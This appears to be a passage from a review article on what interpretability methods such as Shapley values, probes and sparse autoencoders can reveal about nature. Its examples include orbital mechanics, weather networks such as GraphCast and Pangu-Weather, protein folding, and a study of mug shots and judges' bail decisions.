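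Chen and colleagues illustrate the choice with two datasets. They trained a model to predict which borrowers on a lending site would default, ranked the inputs for each applicant, and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen. For a linear model, the interventional value is

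φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the input's weight and μᵢ its average. That is exactly how much the model's score changes when someone sets the input to its average. The test confirms that interventional values are useful to an applicant who wants a different decision from this model, but it does not show whether the changes would make her more likely to repay a loan.

The other example used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 randomly chosen genes. The model was a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and discard the rest. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they gave some credit to genes that the model had discarded. Switching to a linear model that spreads weight among correlated inputs achieved much the same improvement, in seconds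 instead of six hours.

This is good evidence that sharing credit helps researchers choose genes to test. It is weaker evidence about finding causes in practice, because Chen and colleagues ensured that all the causes were among the measured genes and that nothing else affected both the genes and the response. Observational values can also give credit to an input that the model never received. For example, they assigned some importance to body mass index in a model of mortality trained without it, because it is correlated with inputs the model did use.

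The continuity requirement gives another reason to prefer observational values for inference. When x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.99, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ make almost the same predictions, with a mean squared difference of 0.02. When both inputs equal 1, the interventional values are (1, 0) for f = x₁ and (0, 1) for f = x₂. The observational values are (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505), so the two models get nearly the same description.

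Two methods that both account for correlation between inputs can still measure different things. Suppose Y is x₁ plus random noise, and the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is again 0.8. Conditional feature importance measures how much worse the predictions become without an input when all the others are known. It is zero for x₂, which adds nothing once x₁ is known. SAGE, a relative of Shapley values that divides predictive accuracy among the inputs, also counts what x₂ contributes alone. By itself, x₂ reduces the squared error by 0.8² = 0.64, and averaging this with its zero contribution after x₁ gives 0.32. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2025) review such measures, with new proofs about how to interpret them and recommendations for scientific inference. In the school example, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the conditional importance of the Portuguese grade excluded zero. This suggests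 that the grade carries information about mathematics that is missing from the rest of a student's record.

### What attribution methods provably cannot do

In the example with a correlation of 0.99, the observational values barely differed between the two models, but the ranking of the inputs was reversed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this problem has no general solution. They consider three properties people want from a ranking of inputs by importance: it should be faithful to the model, stay the same when someone retrains the model, and place every input above or below every other.

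The proof starts with two inputs that are correlated and otherwise interchangeable. Training can produce one good model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking must rank a different input higher for each model, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two inputs unranked. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof in Lean.

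Their survey found unstable importance values in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They suggest training at least 25 models and averaging the results, which reduces reversals to below 1 per cent and gives interchangeable inputs tied values. A tie is often the right answer for a scientist, since the data give her no reason to prefer either input. But a stable result may still not be true of the world, as the asthma pattern showed.

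In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a different limit, on what people can learn about the model itself. Their theorem applies to methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, that have two properties. First, the credit given to the inputs must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for some baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, the credit for an input must depend only on its own function.

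A model with one input shows the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the case of interest be x = 1, so that the input's credit has to be f(1) − f(0). Now compare

f(x) = x² − x

f(x) = x − x²

The formulas x² − x and x − x² both give 0 at x = 0 and at x = 1, so both get zero credit. But if x increases slightly from 1, the output of x² − x rises and the output of x − x² falls. A third model that always returns 0 would also get zero credit, and its output would not change. Someone who sees only the credit cannot tell these three models apart.

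Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any local behaviour, provided that the type of model is flexible enough, as most neural networks are. For any test that relies only on the credit given to an input,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the probability that the test rules the behaviour out when the model lacks it. Both are measured in the worst case among the possible models. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and no test of this kind can achieve a better trade-off between the two than guessing.

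Real networks might be easier to interpret than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight standard datasets. They tested how well different methods could answer two questions: whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods that measure only the model's immediate response sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model many times, which answers both questions directly.

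Despite this result, Shapley values still divide the difference between one output and an average among the inputs, which may be exactly what a scientist wants to know. But it is a mistake to use them to answer a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. To find out what would happen without a criterion, the researchers would have needed to remove it and recalculate the benefit.

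### When a partial dependence plot shows a cause

Despite their name, interventional Shapley values do not reveal causes in the world, because the intervention is on the numbers entered into a program. Observational values do not reveal causes either. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that observational values are the same whether one input causes the other, both have a common cause, or each affects the other. In the example with f = x₁, they are (0.6, 0.4) in every case. If an experimenter could raise x₂ in the world, x₁ would rise with it only if x₂ affects x₁, and the correlation of 0.8 does not show whether it does.

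Freiesleben and colleagues point out that even an analysis that gets the causal relations among the inputs right may describe only what causes the model's prediction. For image models, those causes can also be hard to identify. An engineer can change a single pixel, but a feature such as an enlarged heart appears together with many other features. According to *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, an unmeasured common cause can then distort conclusions about what the prediction depends on.

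Under certain conditions, an ordinary partial dependence plot does show a causal effect in the world. In the school example, it shows the average prediction when the educator gives every student the same Portuguese grade p:

PD(p) = E[m̂(p, Z)]

Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie pointed out in 2021 that this has the same form as a standard formula for estimating causal effects, the back-door adjustment:

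E[Y | do(P = p)] = Σ E[Y | P = p, Z = z] · Pr(Z = z)

The sum runs over all values z of the other characteristics, and "do" means that somebody sets P to p instead of observing it. The two agree if the model closely approximates the optimal predictor and Z satisfies the back-door criterion. The criterion requires Z to account for everything that influences both grades and to contain nothing that the Portuguese grade affects. The data must also include enough students of each kind at the grades in question. *PDP and Causal Interpretation* stresses that people need knowledge of the subject to justify the causal assumptions.

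Suppose that study time is the only other characteristic that matters, and that a quarter of all students study a lot:

| | Portuguese grade of 10 | Portuguese grade of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted maths grade, studies a lot | 14 | 15 |
| Predicted maths grade, studies little | 10 | 11 |
| Share who study a lot | 10% | 50% |
| Conditional plot | 10.4 | 13 |
| Partial dependence plot | 11 | 12 |

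The conditional plot rises by 2.6 points because students with better Portuguese grades also study more. The partial dependence plot uses the overall share of 25 per cent at both grades, so it rises by only 1 point.

If study time affects both grades and nothing else does, the causal effect of the improvement in Portuguese is 1 point, and the partial dependence plot is right. But students who read well may find studying easier and therefore study more. In that case, if there is no common cause, the full effect is 2.6 points, and the partial dependence plot misses the part that comes from extra study. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show what it calls natural direct effects on a model's output, in which the other inputs keep the values they had before the change. The paper also defines a plot of the total effect, but drawing it requires knowing how the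 inputs affect one another.

The data and the optimal predictor are the same in both stories, so a better network would not help the educator choose between them. As *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) notes, nobody can verify or refute the back-door criterion from observational data alone. To choose, the educator would have to know more about how students learn, or offer tutoring in Portuguese to a randomly chosen group and see whether their maths improved. For an experiment, she would also have to decide what she means by raising a student's Portuguese grade, since better teaching might improve the student's maths but more generous marking would not.

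## What has been learned about nature by looking inside networks?

Physicists know the law behind the planets' orbits, and meteorologists know a great deal about how storms grow, so they can train a network on one of these systems, look inside it and compare what they find with accepted science. Researchers can't make the same check for how language skills affect mathematics, because nobody knows the right answer. Most of the best work so far studies familiar systems. It provides good evidence about the networks and the methods for studying them, but a scientist learns something new about nature only if the network leads to a claim she did not already accept and evidence from outside the network supports it.

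### Newton's law from the orbits of the planets

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues trained a network on the movements of 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The formula they then extracted from the network for the force between two bodies was Newton's law of gravitation.

The data came from HORIZONS, a NASA service, and gave each body's position and velocity every half hour from 1980 to 2013. The researchers used the first 30 years for training and the last three for testing. Their program was a graph network, which treats the bodies as points and joins every pair with a line. For each line, a small neural network receives the relative position of the two bodies and outputs a vector that plays the role of a force. The program then works out how each body accelerates:

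1. It gives the two bodies in a pair equal and opposite forces.
2. It adds up all the forces on each body.
3. It divides the total by a number vᵢ attached to that body.

The first step is Newton's third law, and the last is his second law, F = ma, with vᵢ in place of the mass. Training adjusted the vᵢ along with the network's weights. The program was not given how the force depends on mass and distance, or any of the masses except the Sun's, which was set to 1 to fix the scale.

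In the test years, the predicted accelerations were wrong by about 0.2 per cent. The researchers then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. It tried more than 100 million formulas on 500 examples of the forces computed by the network. The formula with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was

F = −G · M₁ · M₂ · **r** / r³

Here **r** is the vector from one body to the other and r is its length, so the force falls with the square of the distance.

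The formula predicted the orbits in the test years better than the network it came from, whose simulated planets drifted off course after several months. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error relative to the accepted masses fell from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent.

The remaining errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect their neighbours, such as Mercury and Venus. Newton's theory explains why. The Sun gives a planet of mass m the acceleration

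a = F/m = G · M(Sun) / r²

A planet's mass cancels out of the equation for its motion, so astronomers can learn almost nothing about the mass from the planet's orbit. They can estimate it from the planet's pull on other bodies, such as moons, but Mercury and Venus have no moons.

### Explanation in, explanation out

Beisbart uses "explanation in, explanation out" to mean that scientists can say this network contains an explanation of the orbits only because they built it on Newtonian ideas. He adds that the symbolic regression showed only that certain numbers in the network matched the gravitational forces. Only people who already had the concept of a force could interpret those numbers as forces.

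Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the rediscovery was possible only because of these assumptions. They mention other choices that helped, such as using logarithms for distances that range over several orders of magnitude. They also rotated the data at random during training so that the network would not treat any direction in space as special. They defend making assumptions on the grounds that nobody can discover a theory without them.

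Beisbart's verdict is fair, but the slogan understates the result. The researchers supplied the idea that forces cause accelerations, but not the inverse square or the product of the masses, which the program found by fitting the data. If the same program had trained on balls joined by springs, it should have found a force that grows with distance.

The training data, which gave the positions of 31 bodies every half hour for 33 years, were also calculated using gravitational theory rather than observed directly. Services like HORIZONS calculate such positions by fitting equations of motion to astronomers' observations. The network may therefore have recovered a law that was already in the software that produced its data, much as a weather network learns some of its physics from a reanalysis. This does little harm for planets, because the calculated positions agree extremely well with observations,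 but it would be a serious problem for someone looking for an unknown law.

### Accurate orbits and the wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, left Newton's laws out of the network. They used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters. It trained on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems and learned to predict the next position much as a language model predicts the next word. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

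Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very well. He knew that planets move in ellipses, but not why, and his ellipses were no help with other problems. Newton's mechanics explained the ellipses and applied to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics or could only predict orbits, as Kepler did. They fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on new tasks and examined how it generalised from a few examples. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and velocities determine what happens next, so a network that had learned it should rely on these quantities in new tasks too. The transformer instead made similar predictions for orbits in which these quantities were very different, and different predictions for orbits in which they were similar.

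In the most direct test, they fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet. Given the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions for five separate samples. Each sample produced a different law. One of them was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

This formula does not contain the distance, and neither do two of the others. A comparison program given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

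The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer because the force depends on the planet's mass. The comparison program received the masses, but the transformer could hardly have worked them out from the planets' orbits. The lack of masses does not explain the missing distances, though, since the transformer had the positions needed to calculate them.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict well and still lack the underlying theory. Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move correctly. A transformer may similarly learn enough about an orbit to predict the next position correctly without representing a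 force.

### Two replies from 2026

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the transformer. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of space into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. Bins 3,000 and 3,001 are adjacent, but at the start of training nothing in the network relates them more closely than any other two bins. Liu and colleagues found that in the published network, the best linear readout of a coordinate from the internal representation of the bins had an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents position this poorly will have trouble calculating a force that depends on distance.

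They trained new transformers on ordinary coordinates and added noise to the inputs, which taught the networks to cope with their own small errors. This made the predictions more accurate, but the networks still did not represent forces well. That changed when the researchers limited how many positions a network could see:

| Positions the network sees | R² for reading out the force | R² for reading out the shape of the ellipse |
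|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler would. With two, it has to do something closer to what Newton would do. For a short time step Δt, Newton's second law gives

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + Δt² · **F**/m

The two positions supply everything on the right-hand side except the last term. A network that predicts accurately from those positions alone must compute something equivalent to that term, so it would be surprising if nobody could find the force inside it.

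Liu and colleagues call the restriction a minimal assumption, and it does assume less than building in two of Newton's laws. But they chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two. A scientist who did not know the equation would probably have chosen the most accurate network. That network saw many positions, which made its fitted ellipse less sensitive to noise, so she would have found Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's law. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their readouts work only if researchers already know which quantity to look for.

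Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) defend the original kind of network in the other reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They argue that the test is flawed because fine-tuning destroys the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but left its weights unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from its internal activity. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The correlation was 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the fine-tuned transformer.

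They also examined what fine-tuning had changed. The fine-tuning examples all had a star of the same mass, so they were much less varied than the original training data. After fine-tuning, the units whose weights had changed most carried less information about a planet's speed and distance from its star.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. None of the networks that Internò and colleagues tested had learned to predict a simulated supernova explosion well, and linear probes for the energy of the gas had correlations of about 0.2 at best. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, but the network had learned the task during fine-tuning.

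This is a good reason not to treat fine-tuning as a neutral measurement. But this probe, like the ones for collapsed lungs, cannot show that the network uses the information the probe reads out, as Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out about ordinary probes. Both results could therefore be right, since a transformer might contain enough information for a probe to estimate the force and still not rely on the force on a new task. The probe's estimates were also off by 24.5 per cent on average, and the formula extracted from them contained a leftover term besides 1/r², so someone who had never heard of Newton's law would have had a hard time recognising it there.

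Another result from Internò and colleagues shows how difficult it is to judge an unexpected formula. In a simulation of a red supergiant star, they used the same method to find an expression for the internal energy of the gas:

E ≈ 1.45P + 0.42ρv²

Here P is the pressure, ρ the density and v the speed of the gas towards or away from the star's centre. The first term is close to the textbook value of 1.5P. The paper presents the second as a valid correction for the energy of the moving gas, because it has the right units. But any multiple of ρv² has the right units, and internal energy by definition excludes the energy of the gas's overall motion. The term may appear only because fast-moving gas in this star also tends to be hot.

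### Classic experiments on a weather network

Meteorologists can question a trained network without opening it, by disturbing its input and watching what follows. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather. They began with the average atmosphere for a season, x̄. If someone enters this state into the network N, the output is slightly different, so they subtracted the difference at every step:

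x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

With no disturbance, the average atmosphere now stays exactly as it is. Any change must come from a disturbance in the starting state or from f, which the researchers used to add steady heating. They ran four experiments whose outcomes meteorologists know from theory and observation:

| Disturbance | Response of Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|
| Heating of 0.1 °C a day in part of the tropics | Waves spread into both hemispheres over 20 days, and the winds near the heating formed the pattern that theory predicts |
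| A trough of low pressure over the western North Pacific | Cyclones with fronts developed, followed by smaller storms known as polar lows |
| Low pressure at one level of the atmosphere, with no wind to match | The wind adjusted to the pressure over about 6 hours |
| A weak low-pressure system in the tropical Atlantic | A hurricane developed only if the low was at least about 5 hectopascals deep, and not in dry air |

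The third experiment is the hardest. Away from the equator, the Earth's rotation deflects air flowing towards an area of low pressure until it circles the low. In Pangu-Weather, the air was moving towards the low at about 5 metres per second after one hour. After three hours its speed was about 10 metres per second and it had begun to turn. After six hours it was flowing nearly parallel to the lines of equal pressure. This timing is plausible, because at that latitude the Earth's rotation would turn a pendulum's plane of swing through a right angle in about nine hours. When the researchers repeated the experiment on the equator, where this effect vanishes, the wind turned more slowly.

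In all of Hakim and Masanam's experiments, the effects of a local disturbance spread outwards at realistic speeds. The researchers had expected the network to fail by letting a disturbance affect the whole globe at once, which nothing in its training prevents.

This is better evidence that the model learned physics than a good forecast score, because the smooth, averaged atmosphere in the experiments does not resemble any single day in the training data. However, Hakim and Masanam compared their results with published ones and did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model. They describe the agreement as qualitative, if not quantitative.

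The experiments added nothing to what meteorologists knew about the atmosphere. If the network had produced a hurricane in dry air, meteorologists would have concluded that the network was wrong and kept the theory of hurricanes as it was.

The network can pass these four tests and still get other physics wrong. For instance, the version with a 24-hour step lacks the butterfly effect. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined Pangu-Weather's forecast of Typhoon Khanun. The network reproduced the storm's warm core and the normal relationship between temperature and the height of pressure levels. It reproduced the relationship between pressure and wind less well, and it missed the strong vertical winds, probably because it was not trained on vertical wind, according to the paper.

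### Features inside GraphCast

*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) examines the internal activity of GraphCast, a weather network that covers the globe with a mesh of 40,962 points and stores 512 numbers at each one. Single numbers are hard to interpret, and even the best one located tropical cyclones no better than chance.

Their sparse autoencoder describes the same activity in another way. It learns a list of 4,096 patterns, called features, and rebuilds the 512 numbers at each point by adding up no more than 32 of them:

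**v** ≈ **b** + α₁**w**₁ + α₂**w**₂ + …

Here **v** is the list of 512 numbers, **b** is a constant, each **w** is a feature, and α is how strongly that feature is active. Each description uses only a few of the many available features. The autoencoder is trained only to rebuild the numbers accurately. It receives no labels such as "cyclone", so people have to compare the features with the weather afterwards.

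One feature matched tropical cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single number. F1 combines the share of cyclones found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. MacMillan and Ouellette then changed the strength of this feature by up to 50 per cent at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. Strengthening it produced faster winds and lower pressure, and weakening it had the opposite effect. The storm kept roughly to its path and faded over land, except after the largest increase, which produced an impossible runaway storm.

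For moderate changes, the wind and pressure around the eye also stayed in the balance that physics requires:

g · ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + f · v

The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, where Z is the height of a pressure level and r is the distance from the eye. The right side contains the centrifugal effect of a wind of speed v and the effect of the Earth's rotation. The balance might mean that the feature represents a complete hurricane, with winds and pressures in proportion. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that GraphCast's later layers may instead have repaired the damage.

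MacMillan and Ouellette's most intriguing finding is a pair of features in GraphCast that follow the extent of sea ice in the Arctic and Antarctic. GraphCast receives no data on ice, so it may infer the ice from its effects on the air. But the features may instead follow something else near the poles that changes with the seasons, as sea ice does. MacMillan and Ouellette say they have shown only a correlation. A more revealing test would be to check whether the features weaken in years with unusually little ice for the season.

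Autoencoders trained on a copy of GraphCast with random weights also had features with daily and yearly cycles. These cycles are in the weather data, so even an untrained network can pass them on. The trained network's features corresponded more closely to weather patterns, but some were active at fixed points of GraphCast's mesh whatever the weather. Those features reflect the layout of the program, so not every feature can be taken for a part of the atmosphere.

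In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether retraining the autoencoder would produce the cyclone feature again. They trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast, with different random starting points, and compared the features with records of 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. The best feature's typical F1 score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 across the five. In one autoencoder, it scored much higher than the second-best feature, while in another the two scored almost the same. One autoencoder had separate features for a storm's location and the shape of its pressure field, but in the main one a single feature was best at both.

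The individual features therefore depend on the autoencoder as well as on GraphCast. Liu, Li and colleagues argue that the general organisation is stable, because every autoencoder spread information about a storm's position, strength and pressure over several partly overlapping features. The stability is loose, though. By their measure, the information about pressure was concentrated in about one of the four leading features in some autoencoders and spread over nearly three in others. A single autoencoder is not enough to conclude that nature has one variable for "cyclone", or that it has four.

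They also found that in the deeper layers, the leading feature matched the storm's position six hours later better than its current position. Researchers at LMU Munich study the same progression more directly by sending GraphCast's intermediate states straight to the part of the network that produces the forecast, which gives a weather map for every layer. According to slides from a workshop at ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, the first maps are a sensible rough guess, later layers add smaller details, and the balance between wind and pressure also appears late. The layers are steps in a calculation, and their order doesn't show how wind and pressure adjust to each other over hours in the atmosphere.

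### A protein's shape and how it folds

The same difference between a result and the process behind it exists in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold, the best-known structure predictor, takes the amino acid sequence and returns the shape. It learned from shapes that laboratories had measured after the proteins folded, so its training examples don't record which parts of the chain came together first or how folding sometimes goes wrong.

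A protein could reach the same folded shape by many routes. AlphaFold can also predict the shape using clues unrelated to the route. It compares a protein with related ones from other species. Positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution are often neighbours in the folded protein, so a network can place them side by side without representing the forces that hold them there.

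To find out whether a structure predictor has learned about those forces, a researcher has to separate them from the evolutionary clues. She could take amino acids that hold the protein together, replace them with ones that should make it fall apart, and see whether the predicted shape changes. Even a predictor that passed this test would not show the order in which the steps of folding happen. To learn that, biologists have to observe the chain while it folds or simulate its movements.

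Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to find biologically meaningful features in protein language models, which are networks trained on amino-acid sequences. MacMillan and Ouellette cite several such projects, including InterPLM by Elana Simon and James Zou. A feature that matches a type of site biologists have already catalogued is a rediscovery, like the cyclone feature in GraphCast. It is more interesting if it also marks a site missing from the catalogue. The catalogue may be incomplete or the model may be wrong, and a laboratory test of that protein could show which.

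### Claims that go beyond the network

A few projects have produced claims that scientists did not already accept. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, describes one that used an earlier version of the method behind the rediscovery of Newton's law. Researchers trained a graph network on a detailed simulation of dark matter, the invisible material that makes up most of the matter in the universe. They then used symbolic regression to produce a new formula that uses the masses of nearby structures to predict how concentrated the dark matter is. Nobody had put this formula into the simulation. It is a discovery about the simulation, however, and will hold for the universe only as far as the simulation is right, so astronomers would have to compare it with observations of galaxies.

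In meteorology, the outside check is often a physics-based model. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) uses a network called FuXi to search for the small disturbance that would grow fastest in the forecast of a tropical cyclone, which suggests where extra measurements would help most. The researchers then add the same disturbance to WRF, a conventional weather model, to see whether it grows there too. Hakim and Masanam recommended this approach of using a fast network to try many ideas and a slower physics-based model to test the promising ones. Testing in WRF is essential here because the usual weather networks underestimate how fast the smallest disturbances grow.

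In 1969, the meteorologist Jule Charney suggested that a continuing record of temperatures would be enough to work out the winds and pressures too. The Charney conjecture had fallen out of favour, but *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) reports that its results confirm it. The researchers ran 60-day forecasts with four networks. Partway through, they began to supply perfect values for one quantity, such as temperature, and checked whether the networks' other predictions improved as well.

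The experiment is a good reason to take the conjecture seriously again, but does not confirm it. The networks learned from data produced partly by a physics-based model, and such models link temperature to wind. The networks also disagreed, since GraphCast did much worse than the other three and became unstable in one setting. Testing the conjecture on the atmosphere would require real temperature measurements, with their gaps and errors, and independent wind measurements.

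The best-supported new claim about nature is that the atmosphere's large-scale state, without the small details, contains enough information to predict the large-scale state more than a week ahead, and that about 40 years of records are enough to learn how. This claim came mainly from the networks' forecasts. Edward Lorenz, who discovered the butterfly effect, and others doubted that anyone could forecast well from past data alone. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, one estimate was that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Networks trained on about 40 years now forecast the large-scale weather skilfully for around nine days. Forecasters can check these predictions against the weather that followed, so the conclusion doesn't depend on knowing how the networks work.

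Forecasts alone could not explain why this is possible, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues rely on their Lorenz 96 experiments, in which errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly when the training data left out the fast ones. They propose that weather networks likewise learn the effect of small-scale processes on large-scale weather without picking up the errors that those processes amplify.

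Their backward networks, which compute past weather from present weather, lagged further behind the forward ones in the tropics than elsewhere. They think this is probably because heating and friction make tropical weather harder to reverse. Nobody has yet tested this explanation separately, but a meteorologist could do so by weakening those processes in the tropics of a physics-based model and training both kinds of network on its output.

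## What changes when the model predicts people?

A network that predicts judges' decisions learns in the same way as one that predicts the weather. Knowing how the network gets its answer does not by itself show how a judge decides, but the two are easy to confuse because a judge, unlike a storm, also turns information into a decision. People also have reasons for what they do, and they may act differently once they learn what someone has discovered about them.

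### A network trained on judges' decisions

Within a day or two of an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another crime. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, looked for other influences in the records of 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. Judges there jailed about 23 per cent of defendants.

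They trained one model on the charge, criminal record, age and gender, and a neural network on only the pixels of the mug shot. They used 22,696 cases for training and 9,604 for their main results. They did not use another 19,009 cases until a journal had accepted the article, and then found similar results in them.

The two models together reached an AUC of 0.780, and the mug shot alone reached 0.625. Since guessing gives 0.5, the face accounts for this share of the predictable part:

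(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) ≈ 45 per cent

Measured by R², the share is about 27 per cent (0.03 out of 0.11), but even the combined model leaves 89 per cent of the variation in judges' decisions unexplained. Jailing rates still varied much more with the face than with the type of crime. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants whose mug shots gave the highest predicted risk of jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was 4.8 points.

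Wu and Zhang claimed that a network could recognise criminals by their faces. Ludwig and Mullainathan's network predicts the judge's actions rather than the defendant's, so they make no such claim.

To test whether the network had only rediscovered known biases, the researchers collected ratings of each defendant's skin tone, attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. They also paid people to guess which of two defendants a judge had jailed, and the guesses were right 51.4 per cent of the time. The ratings and guesses, together with age, gender and race, explained only 22 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions.

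### Altering faces to find the pattern

A saliency map did not help the researchers understand a network that estimates age. It highlighted nearly the whole face, because age shows almost everywhere. Such maps also do not show how a feature would have to change to alter the prediction, so the researchers decided to change the faces instead.

If r(x) is the predicted chance of jail for a photograph x, the obvious method is to adjust the pixels in the direction that raises r. This soon produces something that no longer looks like a face. The researchers therefore trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones. The image-making network, g, turns a list of numbers z into a realistic mug shot. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, write each step of the alteration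 as

z′ = z + η∇r(g(z))

where η sets the size of the step. Every step gives another believable face with a slightly higher predicted chance of jail. In one example, the prediction rose from 13 to 41 per cent.

Ludwig and Mullainathan asked participants to interpret the altered faces, because researchers can read their own ideas into pictures. They first tried the method on age, and participants picked the older face 97.8 per cent of the time. They then showed 54 people pairs of faces that differed in the predicted risk of jail. At first the participants did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs they were right 67 per cent of the time. When asked what the difference was, nearly 40 per cent mentioned how well groomed the person looked.

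To find another feature, the researchers trained a new predictor on jailed and released defendants who matched in grooming and skin tone, and altered the faces again. This time about 22 per cent of the comments concerned how heavy or full the face was. Other people then rated real mug shots for both features. Defendants rated as well-groomed or heavy-faced were less likely to go to jail.

### Claims about the network and claims about the judges

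Each percentage in the table is a share of variation explained. Predicting the network is much easier than predicting the judges:

| Information used | Network's predictions | Judges' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Known features, without people's guesses | 22.0% | 1.6% |
| Grooming | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Heaviness of the face | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Grooming and heaviness | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| All named features, with people's guesses | 27.3% | 2.2% |
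| Network's prediction | – | 3.3% |
| Network's prediction and all named features | – | 3.9% |

The participants who learned to tell the altered faces apart learned something about the network. That alone was not evidence about judges, because grooming might have been related only to the network's mistakes. The evidence about judges came from ratings of real defendants, which showed that judges jailed the least groomed quarter 5.5 percentage points more often than the best groomed quarter. The difference for heaviness was 7 points.

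Dell and Rambachan conclude from the 27 per cent figure that most of what the algorithm detects remains unnamed. This is true of the network's predictions, but some of the unexplained variation may be error. The named features predict the judges about two-thirds as well as the network does (2.2 against 3.3 per cent). Adding the network's prediction to the named features raises the total to 3.9 per cent, so the network contains some information about judges that nobody has put into words.

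The evidence for heaviness is stronger than the evidence for grooming. Controlling for all the other named features cut the association between grooming and judges' decisions by about half and left it only marginally significant. Adding the network's prediction reduced it to nearly zero. Heaviness still predicted judges' decisions after that addition, so the human raters had captured something about heaviness that the network had missed.

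These are associations, so a judge might be responding to something else that accompanies a tidy appearance. The associations remained when the researchers accounted for signs of drug problems, poor mental health and poverty. They also ran an experiment in which ordinary people played the judge. Each invented defendant had a randomly chosen charge and criminal record, and a generated face that was randomly made more or less groomed or heavy. Participants more often chose to jail defendants with less groomed or thinner faces. Because the faces were varied randomly, this is good evidence that they affected the choices, but the participants were not judges and nobody went to jail. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that only a field experiment could settle the question.

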